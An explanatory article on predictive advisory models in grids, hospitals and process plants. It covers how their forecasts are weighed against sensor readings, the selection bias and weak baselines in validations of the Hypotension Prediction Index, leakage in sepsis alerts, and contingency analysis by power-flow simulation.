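# Predictive advisory models in safety-critical systems: building them and weighing their forecasts against sensor data

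## What a predictive advisory model does and what a sensor does

A predictive advisory model is a computer model that forecasts trouble in a running system and passes the forecast to the people in charge, who decide what to do. Operators of power grids, hospitals, dams and process plants use such models alongside their sensors. A sensor measures the present value of one quantity at one place. The model combines many of these measurements with its builders' knowledge of how the system behaves to estimate where the system is heading. Operators want that estimate because waiting for a sensor reading to cross its alarm threshold may leave them too little time to respond.

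Grid control rooms use contingency analysis to simulate what would happen to the network if it lost a given line, transformer or generator. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the real-time version as a tool for predicting electrical conditions after such a loss. In operating theatres, monitoring software warns the anaesthetist when a patient's blood pressure is likely to drop too low in the next few minutes. River forecasters feed rainfall and upstream levels into a model of the catchment, which predicts the flow for the coming hours or days so that a dam's operators can make room for the water before it arrives.

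Process plants use look-ahead simulation, which runs a model of the plant faster than real time. *Advisory Systems and Prediction Results*, a software manual from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, gives a sample forecast that the pressure in a separator will reach 85 bar in 45 minutes, above the limit of 80, with advice to reduce the inlet flow or open a bypass. A model can also learn the plant's behaviour from data. In *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting*, Ben Yosef (2025) trained a neural network on three months of minute-by-minute records from 31 plant sensors to forecast limit violations 12 minutes ahead.

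### System stress

All of these models estimate system stress, or how close a system is to a limit beyond which it fails or someone must shut it down. For a single quantity *x* with an upper limit *L*, the ratio *x/L* is an adequate measure. The limit may be physical, such as the pressure at which a vessel bursts, but more often it is a rating that engineers have set some margin short of the physical limit.

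A whole system can be under much more stress than any single gauge shows. In *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) describe a case on a synthetic grid where three lines run side by side between two substations. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit, so both readings look safe. But if either line fails, the remaining line has to carry the load of both. An experienced operator can estimate that load by mental arithmetic at 140% of the line's limit, and the simulation gives 134.8%. The remaining line would then trip (disconnect itself), and the failure could spread into a blackout. The grid software they describe therefore grades each possible loss by its consequences. A loss that would bring other equipment to 95% of its normal rating counts as "potentially harmful", and one that would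 push it past 100% counts as "harmful".

### Readings, nowcasts and forecasts

A sensor reading is a direct or nearly direct measurement of the system's present state, such as the power flowing through a line at the substation where the meter is installed. A nowcast is the model's estimate of the present state. In power grids, a program called the state estimator computes a nowcast by fitting a single consistent network state to thousands of measurements. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. A forecast is the model's estimate of a future state or of the probability of a future event.

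Grid operators have to assess present and possible future conditions together. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the United States, quotes NERC's glossary in *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020). The glossary defines a real-time assessment as an evaluation of both "existing (pre-Contingency) and potential (post-Contingency) operating conditions". Some standards require an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and according to Anderson and colleagues, most utilities run theirs every five. ReliabilityFirst adds that a person makes the assessment, using material the software supplies.

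The practical difference between a nowcast and a forecast is how soon an operator can detect an error. The operator can compare a nowcast of line flow with the meter immediately, but must wait 45 minutes to check a forecast that pressure will be high in 45 minutes. If the operator opens the bypass in the meantime and the pressure stays down, the operator cannot be sure whether the action prevented a rise or the pressure was never going to rise.

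Forecasts are also conditional. Contingency analysis gives the state of the grid if a line fails, but not how likely that failure is. The sample forecast in Equinor's manual assumes, among other things, that inlet conditions stay constant and no equipment trips. When one of these assumptions fails, the forecast can be badly wrong even if the model's calculations are correct.

### Why a reading is also an inference

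A gauge usually deserves more trust than a forecast, but its readings also depend on assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication from the measurement outcome. The indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on its display. The outcome is a claim about the object being measured, for example that its mass is 20 grams, give or take one, with a probability of 68%. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration.

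Those assumptions fail in ordinary ways. A measuring rod lengthens as it warms, so its measurements come out short until someone corrects for the temperature. A calibration error like this is hard to spot because the instrument still gives steady, plausible readings. Delay also causes error, and Dasanayaka lists it, along with frequent maintenance, among the drawbacks of hardware sensors in the process industries. The error equals the delay multiplied by the rate of change, so it is largest when the system is changing fastest. If pressure climbs one bar a minute and the reading is five minutes old, the true pressure is five bar higher than the display shows.

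The placement of a level sensor contributed heavily to the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Operators were starting up a 170-foot distillation tower, and the level transmitter they relied on covered a span of about five feet near the bottom. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the transmitter's readings with the levels that investigators later reconstructed. At 11:50 a.m. the transmitter showed 8.4 feet and falling, but the liquid was at 98 feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet, while the liquid was at 158 feet. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180. The operator at the control board had thought the reading was accurate and believed that a falling level was normal as a tower heated up.

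Other instruments on the tower had failed. The sight glass, meant for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years. A flow signal showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through a valve that was shut. The board still held enough information to show that the level reading was wrong, because at 10:10 a.m. 20,000 barrels a day were going in. Even if the false outflow had been real, the tower would have been gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day. Subtracting flow out from flow in is about the simplest nowcast possible, and it would have shown the tower filling while the gauge showed it draining.

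An instrument can also work perfectly and still mislead operators if it measures something closely related to what they need to know, but not the thing itself. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water poured out through it. A light on the control panel showed only whether the power that opened the valve was on, so when the power went off, the operators thought the valve had shut. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff assumed that it did as long as the water level in another vessel, the pressurizer, was high enough. That assumption was wrong, and the core partly melted.

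### Soft sensors

The staff at Three Mile Island estimated a level they could not measure from another that they could. Engineers now do this deliberately with software. IEEE's *Soft Sensors* defines a soft sensor as a mathematical model that estimates a quantity "difficult or impossible to measure directly" from others that a plant measures cheaply and continuously. A typical case is the concentration of a product in a reactor. The laboratory result may take hours, so software computes a value from temperature, pressure and flow. That value can appear on the operator's screen beside the measured readings, in the same format, with nothing to mark it as a calculation.

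For the purpose of weighing evidence, a soft sensor belongs with the models, as a nowcast (an estimate of a present value). The line between sensors and models is a matter of degree, since every reading involves some inference, but a usable test is whether the number would still be right if every other instrument on the unit went wrong. A thermocouple (two joined metals that produce a voltage depending on temperature) passes because the relation it relies on holds in any plant. A soft sensor fails because it depends on its input sensors. It also depends on a relation between them that held when its builders collected their data, and a new feedstock or a worn catalyst can change that relation. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, still count stability under changing conditions among the field's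 unsolved problems.

Mistaking a soft sensor for a real one causes a particular problem when an operator uses it to check a forecast. If the soft sensor and the forecasting model both rely on the same faulty temperature transmitter, their outputs will agree but both be wrong, and the operator will count one piece of evidence as two.

### Between the alarm and the automatic controller

An advisory model forecasts what the system will do and leaves any action to a person. A plain alarm sounds when a reading crosses a fixed threshold, which requires no forecast. An automatic controller acts on the system without waiting for a person.

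The same forecast can be used to advise an operator or to control a process. Equinor's manual shows one look-ahead result going to operators as an alert and, in a separate arrangement, to a controller that uses it to choose its next move. Only the first use is advisory. American medical regulation makes this distinction in law. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) covers software that predicts cardiovascular events from vital signs, and specifies that such a device "is not intended to independently direct therapy". eCFR's *Cardiovascular Monitoring Devices* lists the heart monitor with a simple rate alarm as a separate device type. Anderson and colleagues report that power grids have a small amount of automation but that human operators take most control actions.

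Industrial engineers use the Purdue model to divide a plant's control equipment into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and the local controllers that regulate a single process are at level 1. Level 2 holds the screens and supervisory systems for one process or production line, level 3 the systems for the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places early-warning alerts to operators at level 2 and decision support at level 3, so advisory models usually run at those levels. Predictive models also run at level 1, but there they mostly support the controller.

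A person who decides whether to act on a forecast can notice when it makes no sense. The model therefore helps only if that person reads its warnings correctly, and a few quantities matter most for doing so.

### Counting warnings and events

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. It has to be long enough for the operator to understand the warning, choose a response and see it take effect. Twelve minutes is plenty for closing a valve from the control room but probably too short if someone has to drive to the site.

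The other quantities come from counting. For example, a hypothetical plant might run an advisory model for 1,000 shifts, with at most one warning and one event in each. It counts a warning as correct if the event follows in the same shift.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No warning | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how often the event occurs, in this case in 20 of 1,000 shifts, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model warned of, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that were followed by an event, 16 out of 65, or about 25%. People often confuse the last two. A vendor can truthfully advertise that the model catches 80% of events, even though operators see no event after about three in four warnings.

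The base rate connects the two figures. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the share of uneventful shifts that still get a warning (here 49 out of 980, or 5%). Then

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If the same model, with *s* and *f* unchanged, is used at a plant where the event is ten times rarer, with a base rate of 0.2%, only about 3% of warnings precede a real event. At a base rate of 20%, the figure is 80%. The model is equally good in both cases, so its positive predictive value at one site doesn't reliably indicate its value at another.

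A warning that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the table, a warning raises the chance of an event from 2% to 25%, which may well justify checking the equipment if the event is serious. The absence of a warning lowers the chance to about 0.4%, but four of the 20 events came without one. The raw counts matter too, because a sensitivity of 80% based on 20 events could easily have been 70% or 90% by chance. The FDA asks makers of predictive heart and circulation software for these figures "in both percentage and number form", and for the expected time between output and event.

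Neither the model nor the sensor should automatically override the other. The level gauge at Texas City looked normal for hours while the tower filled, and most warnings from a forecasting model with a respectable record can still be wrong. Sooner or later, an operator will have to decide what to believe and what to do when the model forecasts trouble but every gauge looks normal, or when a gauge looks bad but the model forecasts nothing unusual.

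## Choosing the event to forecast and the baseline to beat

How far an operator should believe a forecast depends partly on decisions the model's builders made before fitting it to data: what counts as the event, how far ahead to look for it, what action the warning should allow, and which simpler alarm the model has to beat. A poor decision on any of these can produce a model that scores very well in tests but adds almost nothing to what the operator can already see on a gauge. Anaesthetists have argued for years over whether this happened with a commercial product that warns of low blood pressure during surgery.

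### Event, horizon and action

"Low blood pressure" is too vague for a computer to count in old records. Anaesthesia researchers usually define the event, hypotension, as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least one minute. The one-minute rule excludes momentary dips. A definition must also specify when an event ends. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) treats an event as over once the pressure has stayed at 65 mmHg or above for a minute. Without such a rule, a pressure hovering around 65 mmHg could count as one event or ten, which would change every figure computed from the count.

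The event a model forecasts is usually a proxy for a worse outcome. Anaesthetists watch the 65 mmHg threshold because patients who spend time below it have more kidney injury, heart damage and deaths after surgery. This is an association, and nobody has yet shown that the low pressure itself causes most of the harm. A model could therefore forecast hypotension perfectly without improving patients' outcomes.

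The horizon (how far ahead the model looks) should depend on the action the warning is meant to allow. An anaesthetist can inject a drug that tightens the blood vessels, which takes effect quickly, or run in fluid, which takes longer. A dam operator who has to lower a reservoir may need a day. The lead time must be long enough for the slowest action the warning is meant to allow. A longer horizon makes the forecast harder, but it also makes the event more common, because more patients become hypotensive within 15 minutes than within five. The higher base rate tends to raise the positive predictive value, so figures for different horizons aren't directly comparable. False alarms can also do more harm when they prompt a needless dose of a drug than when they prompt a glance at the patient.

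### Why the baseline is an alarm on the same sensor

A quantity near its limit is more likely to cross it soon than one far away. The current reading therefore has some predictive value, and an alarm set to sound before the limit is reached is a forecasting model with one input. Blood pressure monitors often sound at 65 mmHg, when hypotension has already started. Raising the setting to 72 gives a couple of minutes' notice without any new software.

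A model that takes the sensor reading as one of its inputs can always match such an alarm by giving the other inputs no weight. A high score is thus no evidence that the other inputs contribute anything. The figure to look for is a difference:

$$\text{added value} = \text{score of the model} - \text{score of the baseline}$$

with both scores computed on the same data and for the same definition of the event. A model that scores 0.95 where the plain alarm scores 0.94 adds less than one that scores 0.80 against 0.70.

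Builders can choose from several simple baselines, some much weaker than others. One is the current reading, and another is its recent change. A third extends the trend in a straight line. If *x* is the reading now and *y* was the reading *n* minutes ago, the forecast for *n* minutes ahead is 2*x* − *y*. For example, if a pressure has fallen from 78 to 72 in the past five minutes, the forecast for five minutes from now is 66.

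In *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues tested all three baselines in 100 surgical patients in 2024. They compared them by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen moment before an event than to a randomly chosen moment that did not precede one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For hypotension within five minutes, the current pressure scored 0.88, the straight line 0.85 and the recent change 0.66. Recent change does badly because it ignores the starting point, and a fall from 80 to 70 is more worrying than a fall from 100 to 90. Almost any model will therefore look good if recent change is the baseline.

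### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The product in dispute is the Hypotension Prediction Index, software for hospital monitors. Edwards Lifesciences developed it and sold it until 2024, when Becton Dickinson bought that part of the business. Hatib and colleagues introduced the index in 2018. It uses the arterial pressure waveform, the curve that the pressure traces with each heartbeat, usually measured with a catheter in an artery and in newer versions with a finger cuff. The developers considered 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. They have not published which ones, though mean pressure was among the candidates.

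The model itself is a logistic regression, one of the oldest methods in statistics. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{23} x_{23})}}$$

The monitor shows an index from 0 to 100, with higher values meaning that hypotension is more likely. An alert sounds at 85. If the index stays there for 40 seconds, a window pops up suggesting treatment and showing further measurements that help the anaesthetist decide whether the patient needs fluid, a drug to tighten the vessels or one to strengthen the heartbeat. In Rellum and colleagues' data, hypotension followed 31% of the alerts at 85 and 56% of the pop-ups, so an index of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of hypotension.

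In the developers' own test on outside patients, the index reached an AUC of 0.95 five minutes ahead. The figure looked excellent, but the shape of the ROC curve made two Danish researchers suspicious.

### How the choice of data gave away the answer

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, noticed that at some threshold the index appeared to catch more than 60% of events with no false alarms. That makes *f* zero in the formula for positive predictive value, so every warning comes true whatever the base rate. They thought this hardly credible in an operating theatre, where bleeding, the surgeon's actions and the anaesthetic can all change blood pressure without notice.

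They found a likely explanation in how the developers had picked their examples. For hypotension, the developers took the waveform 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an event, whatever the pressure was at that moment. For the uneventful examples, they took the midpoint of 30-minute stretches, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension, in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. This excluded periods when a patient's pressure stayed at 72 for a while and then recovered, so in the data a pressure below 75 always preceded hypotension.

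Some invented figures show what this does to a plain alarm at 75 mmHg.

| Pressure now | Hypotension follows | No hypotension, all moments | No hypotension, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75 mmHg | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| 75 mmHg or above | 100 | 8,900 | 8,900 |

Across all moments, the alarm catches 300 of 400 events and is right 30% of the times it sounds. After selection, the same alarm still catches 300 of 400 events but is right every time it sounds. Enevoldsen and Vistisen ran a similar exercise with simulated pressures, and selection alone raised the AUC of the current pressure from 0.75 to 0.93.

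The developers used the same rule to choose their training data, so the problem probably affected the model as well as its test scores. In those data, a pressure below 75 was a perfect predictor, and weighting anything else could only make the fit worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore expected the index to be little more than the mean pressure on a different scale, at least in the range that matters. They could not prove this, because the algorithm is secret and their simulation covered only the pressure, but others could check it.

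Most of the later studies did not settle the matter. Of the eight validations that Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of, three used the same selection and three more showed the same odd curve without explaining how the researchers had picked the uneventful examples. One, by Ranucci and colleagues, avoided the bias by taking all its samples at a fixed time before the event or non-event, and got an AUC of 0.77, though from only 77 events. Only one compared the index with the current pressure. It found a clear advantage for the index, 0.93 against 0.81, but only the index's curve had the odd shape, and the paper gave too little detail to explain why. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, also discuss an erratum that withdrew the main conclusion of one published validation.

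Even without the bias, researchers who start from a chosen set of events and non-events set the base rate themselves. Ranucci and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 12.6% for an index above 85, and the developers reported 93.2% for an index above 39. Neither figure gives the chance that a patient in surgery is about to become hypotensive, because the researchers decided how many uneventful examples to include. The remedy is to go through the whole recording in chronological order, checking whether the event followed each alert and whether an alert preceded each event.

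A test that runs forward in time still requires decisions about which moments to count. If a patient is already hypotensive, forecasting hypotension in five minutes is easy, and including such moments makes every method look better. If the anaesthetist treats the patient after an alert, the hypotension may never occur. *Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* (2025) tested several models on two surgical datasets with and without such segments, and the models' ranking depended on whether they were included. It recommends leaving both kinds of segment out of the test data.

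### The index against a plain pressure alarm

Rellum and colleagues compared the index with simple alarms set at each whole number from 70 to 75 mmHg, a comparison the early studies lacked. Their recordings came from 91 patients at a hospital in Amsterdam, covered 21,109 minutes and included 448 episodes of hypotension. The clinicians had not seen the index during surgery, so none of them had reacted to it. An alert counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began, and the researchers excluded alerts that an apparent treatment had cut short.

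| Alert | Mean lead time (minutes) | Positive predictive value | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.6 | 56% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85, immediate | 2.4 | 31% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 | 1.8 | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 71 | 2.1 | 31% | 0.4% |
| Pressure below 72 | 2.2 | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 73 | 2.8 | 28% | 3.0% |
| Pressure below 74 | 3.2 | 25% | 2.1% |
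| Pressure below 75 | 3.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | same as pop-up | 50% | 0.5% |

The index has no real advantage in lead time. Its pop-up came about 35 seconds earlier than a pressure alarm set at 70, about 20 seconds later than one set at 75, and at the same time as those set at 72 or 73. The pop-up and the alarms all missed very few events. The pop-up's advantage is that it is right more than half the time, while the pressure alarms are right between a fifth and a third of the time.

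But the pop-up had a 40-second persistence requirement, and the pressure alarms did not. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same requirement to pressure, the figure for an alarm at 72 mmHg rose from 27% to 50%. Without the requirement, the figure for the index dropped to 31%. So most of the pop-up's apparent advantage came from the requirement, which filters out brief dips and which any monitor maker could add to an ordinary alarm. The index still leads by about five percentage points, but that gap may be partly chance. Rellum and colleagues report confidence intervals of a fraction of a point around these percentages, which is much narrower than 448 events in 91 patients can justify.

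Mulder and colleagues found much the same in their 100 patients. The index had an AUC of 0.89 for predicting hypotension within five minutes, compared with 0.88 for the pressure. An alarm at 73 mmHg agreed with the index alert 97% of the time, and positive predictive value was 32% for the index and 33% for an alarm at 72 mmHg. For practical purposes, an index of 85 is equivalent to a pressure of 72 or 73 mmHg, which is close to what Enevoldsen and Vistisen had predicted.

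In Amsterdam, the straight-line forecast missed 96% of events when predicting five minutes ahead, because blood pressure fluctuates as it falls and a small rise at the wrong moment tilts the line upwards. Extending the trend is a natural baseline for a tank that fills steadily, but a plain threshold can be harder to beat when the quantity is noisy, so a builder should try both.

The mean lead time for useful warnings was two and a half minutes, well short of the advertised "up to 15 minutes". The developers trained the index on waveforms from 5, 10 and 15 minutes before hypotension. Rellum and colleagues explain that the signs in the waveform build up gradually, so training on a pattern from 15 minutes before an event does not guarantee an alert at that point. Two and a half minutes is enough time to inject a drug but probably not to run in much fluid.

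### What the index's defenders reply

The developers anticipated part of the criticism. Their selection left out cases where the pressure ended up between 65 and 75, and they argued that a false alarm followed by a pressure in that range does little harm and might even be useful, since such a patient deserves attention anyway. That is a reasonable view of what an alarm is for, but it doesn't justify the reported accuracy, and the same argument would apply equally to a pressure alarm.

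In 2024 Davies, Sessler and colleagues, a group with ties to the manufacturer, answered the charge of bias by analysing earlier recordings forwards in time. The index kept an AUC above 0.9, but so did the current mean pressure. Their result therefore supports the index's accuracy but does not settle whether it adds value beyond the pressure reading.

Rellum and colleagues do not dismiss the index. They found a range of pressures at the same index value, which could mean that the algorithm picks up something in the shape of the waveform. They also point out that two quantities can be strongly correlated while one moves a minute before the other, so correlation alone would not make them interchangeable. A scale from 0 to 100 conveys urgency in a way that a single threshold does not. Hospital monitors did not offer a pressure alarm with a 40-second delay, and no one had tested such an alarm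 in a trial, whereas the index had been through many trials.

Their last point is the strongest for a hospital choosing equipment today, but it is a weak defence of the forecast itself, because an alarm delay is a software setting. Vistisen and Enevoldsen want the index validated again or rebuilt until it outperforms a free pressure alarm.

### Whether acting on the index helps patients

Many randomised trials have compared surgery guided by the index with ordinary care, and together they found less hypotension in the guided groups. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 trials with 789 patients and found that the index group spent about 16 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg. The effect varied widely between trials, and one of the larger ones, with 214 patients, found no reduction.

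In *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (2025), Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues pooled eight trials in major surgery and found about 20 fewer minutes of hypotension in the index-guided group. They rated this part of the evidence at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients were in that group, and an attentive anaesthetist can influence hypotension.

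Supporters' most striking figure comes from outside the randomised trials. In *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, 406 patients whose treatment was guided by the index averaged nine minutes of hypotension, compared with 25 minutes for patients in historical records. Those earlier patients may differ in many ways from volunteers in a study whose staff are concentrating on blood pressure, so this comparison deserves less weight than the trials.

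None of this has produced a clear fall in kidney injury. Felippe and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.36), where 1 means no difference. In their pooled analysis, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.85 (0.64 to 1.13) and find no clear difference in complications, deaths or time in hospital. Several of them had received fees from Edwards, so any resulting bias would presumably have favoured the index.

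The largest trial dominates that second analysis. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) randomised patients at 28 hospitals in Spain and Jordan and analysed 917 of them. In the index group, a value above 80 triggered fluid or drugs under a fixed protocol. In the control group, anaesthetists followed local practice. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the controls.

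That trial cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit. It was planned to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but kidney injury was rarer than the researchers had assumed. The risk ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.49, which is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. The researchers also did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely staff followed the protocol, so if the index did not help, the trial can't show whether hypotension stayed the same or fell without protecting the kidneys.

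Newer studies fit the same pattern. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 lung surgery patients, in which the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension. Five of 75 patients in that group and three of 71 controls had kidney injury, too few cases to distinguish the difference from chance. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, a pilot trial from December 2025, also reports less hypotension in major maxillofacial surgery.

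Acting earlier also means treating more. In the 28-hospital trial, 89% of the index group received drugs to raise blood pressure, compared with 77% of the controls. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, Szrama, Gezela and colleagues (2025) looked back at 100 aortic operations and found no significant reduction in hypotension with the index, but blood pressure was above 90 mmHg for 38% of the monitored time, compared with 25% with standard monitoring. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start. Still, excessive treatment is to be expected when about half or more of the alerts are wrong.

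### The comparison the trials leave out

In nearly all these trials, the index group differed from the controls in several ways. The index group's staff received a warning before the pressure reached 65 and usually had a protocol for responding. They also knew they were in a study of hypotension. The controls' anaesthetists often aimed to keep the pressure above 65 but had no early alarm. Any of these differences could reduce hypotension even if the algorithm contributed nothing.

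Sometimes the staff treating each group even saw different sensor data. In *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia*, every woman wore a continuous blood pressure monitor, but only the staff treating the index group could see its output. The index group could do well just because its staff saw the pressure continuously, while a conventional cuff takes a reading only every few minutes.

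To isolate the algorithm's effect, a trial has to give the control group an early alarm on the same continuous reading and the same freedom to respond. Two trials have set out to do this. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (Mulder, Florax and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomises 142 patients in the Netherlands to an alarm when the index exceeds 85 or an alarm when the pressure drops below 72 mmHg. The researchers cover part of the monitor so that the clinicians don't know which alarm they are hearing, and measure the depth and duration of hypotension. It is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the plain alarm is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. This suits a comparison with a baseline, because if the two perform about equally, the simpler one is preferable. In Taiwan, National Taiwan University's *Comparison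 Bewteen Intraoperative HPI vs. High Mean Arterial Pressure Threshold* takes the same approach, with treatment aimed at keeping either the index below 85 or the pressure at 73 mmHg or higher.

Until there are results from trials like these, the evidence supports responding early to falling blood pressure to reduce hypotension, but it gives little reason to think that the index has to trigger that response. The two alarms agreed 97% of the time in Mulder's patients, so a large difference between them would be surprising.

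### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

The choice of examples inflated the Hypotension Prediction Index's scores. An input that already contains the answer can also inflate a model's scores. Statisticians call this leakage, and hospital alerts for sepsis are a well-known case.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Alerting software periodically computes a risk score from each patient's electronic record. The record holds vital signs and laboratory results, but also staff actions that reflect what they suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, asks for a lactate test and starts antibiotics. If the software uses those entries, or the results they produce, the score rises. When the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis hours later, the archived data show a high score before the event, so the alert is credited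 with an early warning even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and didn't need it.

The most widely studied example is the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, covering about 38,000 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues also measured the model's added value directly, using the doctors as the baseline. Of the 2,552 people with sepsis, the alert caught 183 (7%) whom the doctors had not treated promptly.

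Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined the effect of timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The Epic model had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell close to 0.5, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after the first signs that staff suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures apply to the original version.

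The last test is hard because doctors recognize the obvious cases quickly. That leaves few hours in which the software could warn them first, and the signs in those hours are faint. But those are the only hours in which an alert can make treatment start sooner, so they are the right ones for judging the software.

Builders in other fields can look for the same fault by asking whether each input would exist if nobody had yet suspected trouble. A temperature reading would, but a maintenance order or an operator's manual override might not, and a model of equipment failure that uses them may be forecasting the engineers' opinion. Builders also need to check timestamps. If a plant database files a laboratory result under the time someone took the sample, a model trained on the archive will have the result hours before any operator could. The safest approach is to reconstruct the data that was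 on the system at the time of each forecast, and to give only that data to both the model and the baseline.

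## Building the forecaster: simulation, learned models and early-warning statistics

After settling the event, the horizon and the baseline, a builder has to decide how to compute the forecast. One way is to simulate the system from its physics. Another is to fit a model to past sensor data. A third is to look for signs in the readings that the system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, which requires neither equations nor records of past failures. Many newer tools combine physics with learning. These methods differ in how far ahead they can warn, what data they need, and how they behave when the system does something it has never done before.

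### Simulating a loss before it happens

Contingency analysis needs the state estimator's nowcast, a model of how the grid's parts connect, each part's rating and a list of losses to test. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that the estimator also supplies values for meters that fail. The program removes one item on the list from the network model, recalculates the flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits. Then it puts the item back and tries the next. The operator receives a list of the losses that would overload a part of the grid or push a voltage out of range.

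Suppose two transformers stand side by side, each rated at 100 megawatts and carrying 70. If transformer B trips, its 70 megawatts have to take other paths. In this invented grid, 70% of that power moves to transformer A and the rest takes longer routes through the surrounding network. Transformer A then carries

$$f_A' = f_A + d\,f_B = 70 + 0.7 \times 70 = 119 \text{ megawatts}$$

or 119% of its rating. The factor *d* is the share of the lost flow that moves to A, and it depends on the layout and electrical properties of the network. As with the parallel lines described earlier, neither gauge shows the problem, and extending their trend would not show it either. The same problem played a part in the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest. The formula also gives the remedy: the pair can survive a loss only if each transformer carries no more than about 59 megawatts, so the operator has to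 move some generation or load elsewhere.

Whether the operator has to do that at once depends on the rule in force. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026) distinguishes preventive analysis, which requires the grid to survive every listed loss without adjustment, from corrective analysis, which assumes there will be time to carry out an action prepared for each loss. If transformer A can tolerate 119% for half an hour, a prepared response may be enough.

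The formula above, called DC power flow, is a linear approximation. It is quick but leaves out voltage magnitudes and the power lost in the wires, so it can reveal an overload but miss a voltage problem. The full calculation, AC power flow, balances the power at every node by solving nonlinear equations, repeatedly correcting an estimate, which takes a lot of computing. According to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025), MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, simulates more than 10,000 possible equipment losses every five minutes on a network of 20,000 nodes, which works out to over 120,000 full solutions an hour.

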